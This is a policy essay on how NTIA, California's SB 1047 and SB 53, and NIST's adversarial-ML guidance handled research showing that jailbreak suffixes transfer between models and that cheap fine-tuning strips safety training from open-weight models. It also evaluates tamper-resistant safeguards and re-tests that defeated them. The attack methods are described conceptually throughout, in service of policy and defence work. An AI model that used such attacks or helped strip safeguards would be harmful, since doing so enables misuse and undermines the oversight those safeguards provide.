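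Some notes differ between the online edition and the PDF. In NTIA's online chapter *Public Safety*, note 72 cites Zou and colleagues and several papers on watermarking for a claim that open models could strengthen cyber defence. This is probably a copying error, because the note is identical to note 73. In the PDF, note 72 concerns the government's own vulnerability scanning. NTIA's online chapter *Background* has a similar problem in note 23, which cites the executive order where the PDF quotes eight public comments.

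### The Llama 2 jailbreak in note 41

According to note 41, a method discovered for jailbreaking Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude. NTIA cites a secondary source for this, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues that weighs the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models and considers alternatives. The original source is almost certainly the July 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, but the claim in note 41 differs from the one in that paper.

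Zou and colleagues used Vicuna and Guanaco, not Llama 2, to tune the suffixes that worked on commercial models. Outside developers had made both by further training LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, and that connection may explain the mistake. The researchers did tune separate suffixes to attack Llama 2, and they also list it among the models that the transferred suffixes affected.

The note also leaves out a large difference between the two commercial models it names. At best, the attack worked on nearly half of the harmful requests to GPT-4 but on only about one in fifty of those to Claude 2. The older Claude 1 resisted the attack no better than GPT-4, so the name "Claude" is ambiguous. The phrase "works on" is literally true, and Zou and colleagues stress that the attack drew answers from Claude that it otherwise never gave. But an official who read only the note could not know how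 rarely the attack worked on Claude 2.

NTIA uses the example to argue that experiments on open weights can help attackers find ways into closed models, because the two kinds of model share properties. The study supports this, but the note leaves out the caveat that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. A suffix tuned on an open model without such a link might transfer less well.

NTIA cites Zou and colleagues by name in notes 73 and 197, where it counts their paper as a benefit of openness, among the research that open weights make possible. It also seems to count the same experiment as a risk, through Seger and colleagues. Both uses are reasonable, since the researchers needed open weights to find the weakness and an attacker would need them to exploit it in the same way. But NTIA does not say in the notes that the risk and the benefit come from one paper.

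### Marginal risk and its three conditions

The research that most shaped the report was a framework for assessing risk, not a study of attacks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out how to judge whether open models make a particular kind of misuse worse. An analyst should name the threat, estimate the risk that exists without open models, and describe the existing defences. The analyst should then give evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies of misuse, including work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to show how much risk open models add.

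The influence is unusually well documented. NTIA cites the paper in fifteen notes and quotes its definition of marginal risk. Bommasani and others also sent in a comment with nearly the same definition, and NTIA quotes sixteen further submissions that urged it to consider marginal risk, from organisations as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA's own definition covers the additional risks and benefits of open weights compared with closed models or with other technologies. To count as marginal in the report, a risk has to meet three conditions:

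1. It is greater for models with open weights than for comparable models with closed weights.
2. It is greater for the large general-purpose models covered by the order than for smaller models or for other technologies, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above what people can already do with published weights. NTIA considers this condition most relevant to policies that would restrict publication.

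*BadLlama* alone could not satisfy this test. It shows that safety training can be removed cheaply from an open model, but Zhan and colleagues had done something similar with GPT-4 through OpenAI's own service, so the advantage of open weights is a matter of degree. Gade and colleagues did not compare their altered model with a search engine. Llama 2 was also already public, so any harm it could do is part of the baseline, not the marginal risk of a later model. The experiment still suggests that people will strip the safeguards from the next open model too, though how much that matters depends on what that model can do.

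A weakness of the third condition is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Each model in a series could pass the test because it is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, even if the last is far more dangerous than the first. NTIA warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, but it does not include this warning in the test or explain how officials should add up small increases in danger.

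The second condition conflicts with NTIA's one firm finding of marginal risk, which concerns sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Researchers had documented large increases in such material since open image models appeared. NTIA concludes that open models increase the risk beyond both closed models and older technology, and cites Kapoor and colleagues on the intimate images. But it names Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model with 860 million parameters, as a source of the problem. That is less than a tenth of the size at which NTIA considers a model covered by the order, so the risk would not count if NTIA's conditions were read strictly. Unlike the attack studies, this evidence concerned harm that had already happened to people.

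### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

NTIA accepts most of what the fine-tuning studies found. It says that people with the weights can remove safety features with far less money and skill than it takes to train a model, that developers can't monitor the result, and that nobody can feasibly reverse a release. It also says that similar defences do not work reliably on open models. An official could take these points as a case for restricting weights.

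NTIA did not recommend restricting open model weights, because it considered what an attacker would gain from them. On biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, it writes that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with public information on the internet. If that is right, removing the refusals from a 2024 model gives a determined person little that they could not already find.

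This is the most important factual claim in the argument, and it has the weakest note. Note 49 cites no evidence for it, only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA wrote that the difference between open models and sources such as search engines "remains unclear", which is more cautious and hard to reconcile with "no uplift". Nearby notes cite RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks, which gives the claim some support, but RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, so its results don't cover every model available a year later.

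The Johns Hopkins center had also told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model trained deliberately on material such as virology papers would help. Gopal and colleagues had trained an altered Llama 2 on such papers, but their study had no control group. It would have been safer to say that no study had yet shown uplift.

NTIA also considered the drawbacks of restricting the publication of weights. Restrictions could slow research on safety and bias, push investment and talent abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept releasing models. Some commenters thought that the First Amendment would protect publishing weights as free speech. NTIA therefore concluded that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk" and that the government should consider intervening once marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. It found the evidence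 insufficient either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out permanently.

The report proposed monitoring instead of restrictions. The government would collect evidence, compare it with preset thresholds, and act when a risk crossed one. An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would assess how much education a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA presents this as an illustration and does not endorse the particular thresholds.

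Neither of the two measures is a refusal rate, which is sensible for open models because officials should assume that someone will remove the refusals. The grid also includes security controls on fine-tuning closed models with certain kinds of data, such as biological or chemical data. This is the closest the report comes to a policy response to Zhan and colleagues, but NTIA does not cite their paper there, and anyone who knew that providers sell fine-tuning could have proposed the option.

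### What the submissions made of removable safeguards

The comments quoted in the report mostly argue about the consequences of removing an open model's safeguards. There is little disagreement about whether people can remove them. The Alliance for Trust in AI came closest to disputing this, writing that large models remained difficult to run and modify, and that it was unclear whether the weights alone would let users "significantly change what they can do".

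The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, wanted officials to compare open models with closed ones, with the internet, and with smaller models "for which controlling proliferation would be much harder if not impossible". By that standard, a $200 fine-tuning attack proves little until someone shows that the altered model is more useful to a criminal than those alternatives. NTIA's first two conditions contain the same three comparisons. The definition that Bommasani and colleagues submitted omits the one with smaller models, so the overlap is modest evidence that CDT influenced the test. CDT also listed security research as something open weights make possible, so it could count attack studies as an argument for openness.

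CNAS, the think tank whose staff had written in 2023 that safeguards were easy to train away, was more concerned about who would get the capabilities. NTIA quotes its comment that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well. NTIA also cites a CNAS forecast that training a leading model could take 1,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. If training becomes that expensive while fine-tuning stays cheap, a published model will save its users more money each year. The fine-tuning prices in *BadLlama* fit this argument well. But CNAS's concern would remain even if nobody removed a model's refusals, because a foreign laboratory can learn from a model's design without asking it anything dangerous.

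OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. NTIA noted that the hackers had chosen closed models although open ones were available, and concluded that keeping weights private would not necessarily keep such people away from AI. Both points can be true. The case shows that a provider can catch some misuse, but nobody knows how much went undetected.

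The Johns Hopkins center described a case in which fine-tuning did more than remove refusals. The developers of Evo, an open model for designing DNA and proteins, had published it with limits on what it could do. Less than a month later, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability "is far from final". This case supports NTIA's claim about augmenting models better than *BadLlama* does, though it concerns a biological design tool and not a chatbot. The center still wanted the government only to prepare export controls in case they became necessary, not to impose them immediately, which is close to what NTIA recommended. GitHub, which hosts a lot of open-source software, said that the available evidence did not justify restrictions.

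NTIA sometimes cited these comments to support something other than what they argued. The report says that open weights help regulators and independent researchers oversee AI, but the note supporting that sentence (note 79) quotes Anthony Barrett's warning that people can remove safeguards "relatively easily" from models with open weights.

### Evidence that arrives after the release

NTIA's own explanation of marginal risk contains the strongest objection to its advice. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they can't measure in advance how much risk a future release will add. NTIA concedes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting weights "might arise only after" developers have released the models in question. By then people will have copies that no order can recall, so a policy of waiting for proof could delay action until the damage is already occurring.

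NTIA replies that new capabilities usually appear first in a company's closed model and reach open models later, so officials can get early warning by testing the closed model. They can then use the interval, which NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", to decide how to respond. NTIA recommended audits of the most capable closed models, required by law where appropriate, and relied on the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, to carry out tests.

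In 2024, estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones varied. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, said it had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta told NTIA that no general estimate was possible. By some of these estimates, a government that needed a year to write a rule would have finished after open models had caught up.

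The attack studies also suggest that closed models are useful as a warning about open ones only if tests measure what they can do without refusals, either by elicitation or with a version that never had safety training. An evaluator who asks a closed model for help with a weapon and gets a refusal has learned only about its safeguards, and an open model with the same abilities will soon lose its own. NTIA repeats the order's rule that models count as dual-use regardless of their safeguards, but its audit recommendations do not tell evaluators to remove those safeguards first.

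NTIA also argues that a ban would remove a source of evidence about risks, because researchers, regulators and companies learn about them by working with published models. But NTIA has already said that such work reveals little about the marginal risk of future releases, which weakens this argument. A more convincing argument against a ban is that researchers who can study open models may find better safeguards, including ones that still work after fine-tuning.

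The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on whether the government can detect dangers early, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It pointed to the red-teaming results that Biden's order required developers to report as a step towards better evidence. That requirement ended with the order, about six months after NTIA published its advice.

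## California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

In 2024, while NTIA was preparing its advice to wait, California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the research nonprofit's advocacy arm. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

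### How the duty took shape

The March 2024 version of the bill already covered changes made to models after release. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis (2024), a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to create a weapon that causes mass casualties. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Developers who could not rule one out had to take reasonable steps to stop people causing such harm with the model or a derivative of it. They also had to keep reviewing their safeguards, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass them", which no developer of an open-weight model could honestly have promised after the 2023 studies.

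The bill also defined when someone other than the original developer became responsible for a modified copy of a model. In the text of early June, this required fine-tuning with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, below which the original developer stayed responsible. That limit is 30% of the 10²⁶ operations at which the bill began to apply, close to the one-third limit that the EU later set for modified models.

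The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." It compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with OpenAI's advice to customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. The committee thus made the main point of the fine-tuning studies, but its evidence came from OpenAI's guide to ordinary customisation. The ten-example experiment of 2023 would have supported the argument more directly.

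The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency revise the limits from 2027. I doubt this would have helped, because a limit low enough to cover a ten-example fine-tune would have imposed legal duties on almost everyone who customised a very large model.

In August, by contrast, Wiener amended the bill so that anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations as a developer. No agency could change that figure, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund. The threshold is 50,000 times the $200 that Gade and colleagues spent on removing Llama 2's refusals. The bill would therefore have placed no duties on the people most likely to strip a model's safeguards, leaving only the original developer to regulate.

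The evidence suggests that open-source developers asked for the $10 million limit. Wiener said it reflected their concerns, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, had objected that a regulator could "arbitrarily change" the threshold, and the August text removed the regulator's power to change the dollar figure. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the limit among the changes in a version that adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, but does not attribute it to Anthropic.

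Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Calvin said this was because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

### The final text, and a gap in it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Assembly committee had estimated that this was roughly ten times the compute used for any existing model. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have counted as the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

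The bill required a developer to write a safety protocol before training, with a procedure for testing both the model and its derivatives. The protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

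This text kept much of the caution in the research. The test was whether the harm was severe and the model contributed materially to it, not whether the model refused or complied. The drafters also included a version of marginal risk by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. They added the words "ordinary person" in August so that a model that pieced together obscure virology papers for a novice would still count, according to Calvin's overview.

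The bill would have required developers to report some safeguard failures even if nobody had been hurt. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls on modifying the model, if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The state could have sought fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

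However, the drafters seem to have made a mistake about cheap fine-tuning. In the June text, a "covered model derivative" included any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The final text added the $10 million figure to that definition as well, so a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, the duties concerning derivatives did not cover a copy whose refusals someone had cheaply removed. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the amended bill, defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version, so the gap was probably accidental. A court might have closed the gap, since developers still had to test for post-training modifications and a harm could count if the original model had materially enabled it.

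### Objections and replies

The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that developers could be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Answer.AI, a research company, argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that the bill could block the development of all large open models because it did not define "deploy" and "release". Ben Brooks of Stability AI warned in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that a law aimed at the largest companies might unintentionally suppress open releases and hurt the small firms and researchers who depend on them.

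Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said the bill would "shackle open-source development". She worried about the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, because few people would build on a model that its maker could switch off. The sponsors conceded this point, and the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls, so it did not apply to weights on other people's computers.

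They made no concession on developers' responsibility for altered copies of their models. According to Calvin, a developer would escape liability if a malicious person could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the original, but could still be liable if the original had materially helped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended this principle in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He wrote that ending a developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model comes close to having no rules for open models, because a developer could add precautions that are "trivial to undo".

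As in the comments to NTIA, few people disputed the research finding. Even Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written by a critic of the bill, accepts that "currently anyone can subvert the safety protections of an open-source model". The disagreement was over who should bear the consequences. A developer of a very capable open model could have complied with the bill by showing that the model was not dangerous even without its refusals. If it was dangerous, the developer would have had to either add safeguards that survive fine-tuning or keep the weights private.

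### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A possible solution appeared on 1 August 2024, four weeks before the final votes. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). They first trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do badly on questions about hazardous subjects. Then they simulated short fine-tuning attacks on it, again and again, and adjusted the original weights so that the attacked copies would still do badly. In simplified form, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

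λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over many such attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between these aims.

The researchers tested the result with the multiple-choice questions by Li and colleagues that NTIA had cited. Guessing gives 25%.

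| Subject | Original model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The unlearning method proposed by Li and colleagues was much less resistant, and the biology score returned to 64.9% after the same attacks. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It helped little with refusals, since the protected model still complied with 63.9% of jailbreak attempts after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version.

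The paper had close ties to the bill. Several authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, including Dan Hendrycks, whom Hyperdimensional calls "the intellectual force behind the bill". Another was Andy Zou, who had led the 2023 work on automated jailbreaks. But neither Calvin's overview nor the section-by-section summary, both published after the paper, mentions tamper-resistant safeguards as a way to comply. The overlap in people shows only that the sponsors could easily have used the result.

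Legislation's influence on research is easier to document than the reverse. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a developer may be breaching its duty of reasonable care if its model can easily be repurposed to cause critical harm, and they offer their method as a tool for regulators. Researchers were responding to the prospect of liability as well as supplying arguments for it.

In December, after the veto, Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 fine-tuning study, and a new team published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). They re-tested TAR and an earlier method called RepNoise, which tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. They used the protected models that the original researchers had released, and only the kind of attack those researchers claimed the models could resist.

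The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. That test involved no randomness. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, the worst run at two of the settings left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

The re-test of TAR repeated three of the original attacks five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%. Fine-tuning on data that should not have contained the removed knowledge also largely restored the score, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

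The original headline figure made such weaknesses hard to see. The August version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 "adversaries" and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. For biology, 20 of the 28 were variations of the same attack on one dataset. Only two were of the type that worked best, so their success barely affected the average. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that weakness themselves. A later revision of their paper, which cites the re-test, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

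The re-test also found a greater loss of usefulness. An updated TAR model often answered even harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also complied with more harmful requests than the unprotected model on one general benchmark (32.2% against 22.2%).

Qi, Wei and colleagues leave open the possibility of durable safeguards, but they want developers to say exactly what a safeguard can withstand. They give the example of burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A law could refer to a rating of this kind. SB 1047 would have required "appropriate" safeguards without specifying how much effort they had to withstand.

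The most promising result since then comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the pre-training data so that their models wouldn't learn it. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and developers can't apply the method to models they have already trained.

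Defences added after pre-training remain weak. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, took defences designed to survive fine-tuning and tested them against two simpler attacks that need very little computing. Attack success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the benchmark. If SB 1047 were in force today, a developer could not responsibly rely on such a defence to justify publishing a model that would be dangerous without it.

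### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its standards did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that they were strict for even the most basic functions of a large system. The message did not mention fine-tuning or open weights.

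Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The fine-tuning studies provided such evidence on whether safeguards would last, but not on whether a model without them could cause a catastrophe. Wiener replied in a statement that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left the most powerful developers with no binding restrictions.

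### Published plans instead of a duty of care

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The Assembly committee's analysis quoted a warning about having to choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting too long, the same dilemma NTIA had faced. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026.

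SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but contains no general duty to take reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a developer's own fine-tuning towards the compute threshold, but has no equivalent of the "covered model derivative". Its requirement to describe security for model weights applies only to unreleased weights.

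The law also requires less than SB 1047 would have when safeguards fail. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised modification of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so removing a published model's refusals is not reportable if nobody is hurt. Where the licence allows fine-tuning, the change probably would not count as unauthorised anyway. Under SB 1047, a failure of the controls on modification could have been reportable as soon as it increased the risk of harm.

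New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published plans and incident reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026.

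Neither law appears to restore the duty for altered copies. So whether a developer tests its model with the refusals removed, or studies what a cheap fine-tune could do to it, depends largely on what it chooses to promise. In California, a company that includes such a test in its framework and then skips it can be fined up to $1 million.

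## NIST's guidance on attacks and misuse

SB 53 leaves developers to decide which attacks they test for and how they describe the results. The closest thing to an official US vocabulary for this is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, published by NIST, the federal standards agency. The edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) covers both generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and systems that classify or predict. Fourteen months later, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) rewrote much of the part on generative AI.

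NIST calls the guidance voluntary, and neither edition has legal force. NIST deliberately does not cover how organisations should decide whether to build or use a system that people can attack. It does want its terms to inform other standards and practice guides, so later rules could also lack any distinction it leaves out. NIST's work continued after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, two months before the 2025 edition came out.

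### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

Security specialists traditionally sort attacks by three goals: making a system unavailable to others, making it produce wrong results, and extracting private information from it. None of these covers a user who wants a working chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, so NIST added a fourth goal for generative AI.

In the January 2024 edition, Vassilev and colleagues called this goal "abuse violations". It meant repurposing a system for the attacker's own ends, such as promoting hate speech, inciting violence against particular groups or scaling up cyberattacks. In 2025 they replaced it with "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. These include safety training and the standing instructions that a company puts before a user's messages.

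The new definition depends on whether someone gets past a model's restrictions, rather than on the harm, as the older one did. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the ways of getting past restrictions are often similar across models and kinds of misuse, so they can classify the methods without listing the harms. This keeps the category stable when companies change their policies. But a false recipe for a bomb counts as much as a working one, provided the model was meant to refuse both. Most of the 2023 studies had the same limitation because they counted how often models complied. The category also excludes fraud committed with a model that has no restrictions.

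The only source cited for the definition is a 2019 magazine article by Oscar Schwartz about a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist language from Twitter users in 2016. Teaching a chatbot such language is closer to tampering with training data than to defeating a restriction. The article is cited only for comparison, but any of the jailbreak studies cited elsewhere would have illustrated the idea better.

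### What the attacker controls

NIST links each type of attack to something the attacker controls. The table gives one example for each kind of control listed in the 2025 edition.

| Kind of control | What the attacker can affect | Example of an attack | In the 2024 list for generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Prompts to the model | Jailbreak | Yes |
| Model control | The weights, through a fine-tuning service or a download | Fine-tuning circumvention | No |
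| Training data control | Some of the training examples | Data poisoning | Yes |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection | Yes |

The 2024 list also included control over a system's source code, which NIST dropped from the generative-AI list in 2025. The 2024 list had no entry for changing a model's weights. This was a serious gap, because Qi and colleagues had shown three months earlier that fine-tuning a model on ten examples could undo most of its refusals.

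The 2025 glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by a system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". An attempt meets this definition even if the model refuses, whereas researchers usually count only the attempts that worked. A company that reported "200 jailbreaks" in NIST's terms could mean 200 failures of its safeguards or 200 attempts that they stopped.

NIST's guidance also uses the word "jailbreak" more loosely than its glossary allows. It describes jailbreaks that a third party hides in material the model will read, and a secret phrase, planted during training, that works as a universal jailbreak. Those attacks require control over documents or training data, so the word alone does not show what access the attacker had.

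NIST draws on a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt to explain why hand-written jailbreaks work. One explanation is that a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and some prompts lead the model to comply. The other is that a request may take a form that the model understands from its general training but that its safety training did not cover. That problem gets worse if a developer improves a model's general abilities without broadening its safety training to match.

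NIST calls a fine-tuning attack "fine-tuning circumvention", at least when someone does it on purpose, and defines the term as "Fine-tuning to remove model refusal behaviour or other model-level safety interventions".

The "model control" category covers both fine-tuning services and downloadable weights, although these two kinds of access leave a defender in very different positions. NTIA's comparison of open and closed models relied heavily on that difference.

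The classification could express the difference because it also grades attackers by what they know. A "white-box" attacker can see the weights, and a "black-box" attacker knows little beyond what the ordinary interface reveals. A fine-tuning customer and someone who downloads the weights both have model control, but the customer has mostly black-box knowledge and the downloader has white-box knowledge. The classification does not apply these grades to fine-tuning circumvention, however, so a regulator who borrowed that term would have to add the distinction.

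### The sources for fine-tuning circumvention

NIST's guidance cites three papers for these attacks, and together they fit the definition well. Reference 132 is *BadLlama*, in which Gade and colleagues altered weights that Meta had published. Reference 153 is *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), in which Danny Halawi and colleagues attacked GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tried to avoid OpenAI's checks. Reference 300 is the paper by Qi and colleagues, who tested both methods. The guidance does not cite the study of GPT-4 by Zhan and colleagues, but it does cite a later paper by Zhan on a different kind of attack.

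The 2024 edition covered the research on fine-tuning more fully in one respect. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that companies often adapt a chatbot by fine-tuning it further, and that this brings risks that "may degrade the safety alignment of the LLM". They were describing ordinary customisation, not an attack. Their source was almost certainly Qi and colleagues, judging by its place in the alphabetical reference list. The finding about harmless data went from a research paper to a federal publication in less than three months.

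The main chapters on generative AI in the 2025 edition have no such warning. The edition now cites Qi and colleagues for the deliberate removal of refusals, which is only part of what they found. A business that consulted it before training a customer-service model on its own records would learn about attackers, but not that its harmless data could weaken the model's refusals. The edition's stated scope may explain the omission, since it excludes failures that involve no adversary. But the 2024 edition had a similar exclusion and still included the warning.

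The new misuse category is also underdeveloped. In 2025 NIST gave most types of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection, which makes it easier for other documents to refer to them. The index lists only prompt injection under misuse. Fine-tuning circumvention has no identifier or section of its own, though it appears in a diagram, the list of attacker capabilities and the glossary.

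NIST therefore offers no defences specifically against it, though its guidance devotes about two pages to defences against jailbreaks. Most of those, such as screening prompts and answers, limiting queries or banning users, suit a company that runs the model on its own computers. Two could also help with open weights. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which may make the model worse at recognising harmful content, or they can try to make a finished model unlearn that material. NIST warns that attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned knowledge. The guidance does not cite the August 2024 paper on TAR, the best-known attempt at the time to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, although it cites other work from later that year.

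### The claim about transferable jailbreaks

Attackers can develop a jailbreak on one model and use it on another. According to NIST, this makes open-weight models "feasible attack vectors for transferability attacks on closed systems". NIST cites the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues (reference 448), which supports the claim because the jailbreak suffixes that worked on commercial models were developed on open ones.

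The word "feasible" is well chosen because it does not imply that the attack usually works. The guidance also names no models, so it avoids NTIA's mistake about Llama 2.

But NIST, like NTIA, leaves out the wide gap between the results for GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the caveat about Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers. The caveat matters more for NIST because its sentence is about open-weight models in general. Someone deciding whether to publish a new model could conclude that it would help attackers as much as Vicuna did, even if its training had nothing in common with that of the closed models.

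The sentence is almost the same in both editions. The 2025 edition replaces "open-source" with "open-weight", which is more accurate because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. It does not update the evidence, so its general claim about closed systems still depends on an experiment with models from mid-2023.

NIST also became more cautious about whether jailbreaks written by language models transfer to other models. Some researchers use one model to write jailbreaks for a second, while a third judges the answers. In 2024 NIST wrote that others had shown such prompts to transfer to closed models, but in 2025 it wrote only that they "may" transfer.

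### Warnings about tests and defences

NIST's guidance accurately reflects researchers' caution about the limits of testing. NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find. It adds that a result describes a model at one moment and can change when someone invents a new attack or the developer improves the model. A company that followed this advice would not treat a single round of red-teaming before release as proof that its safeguards work.

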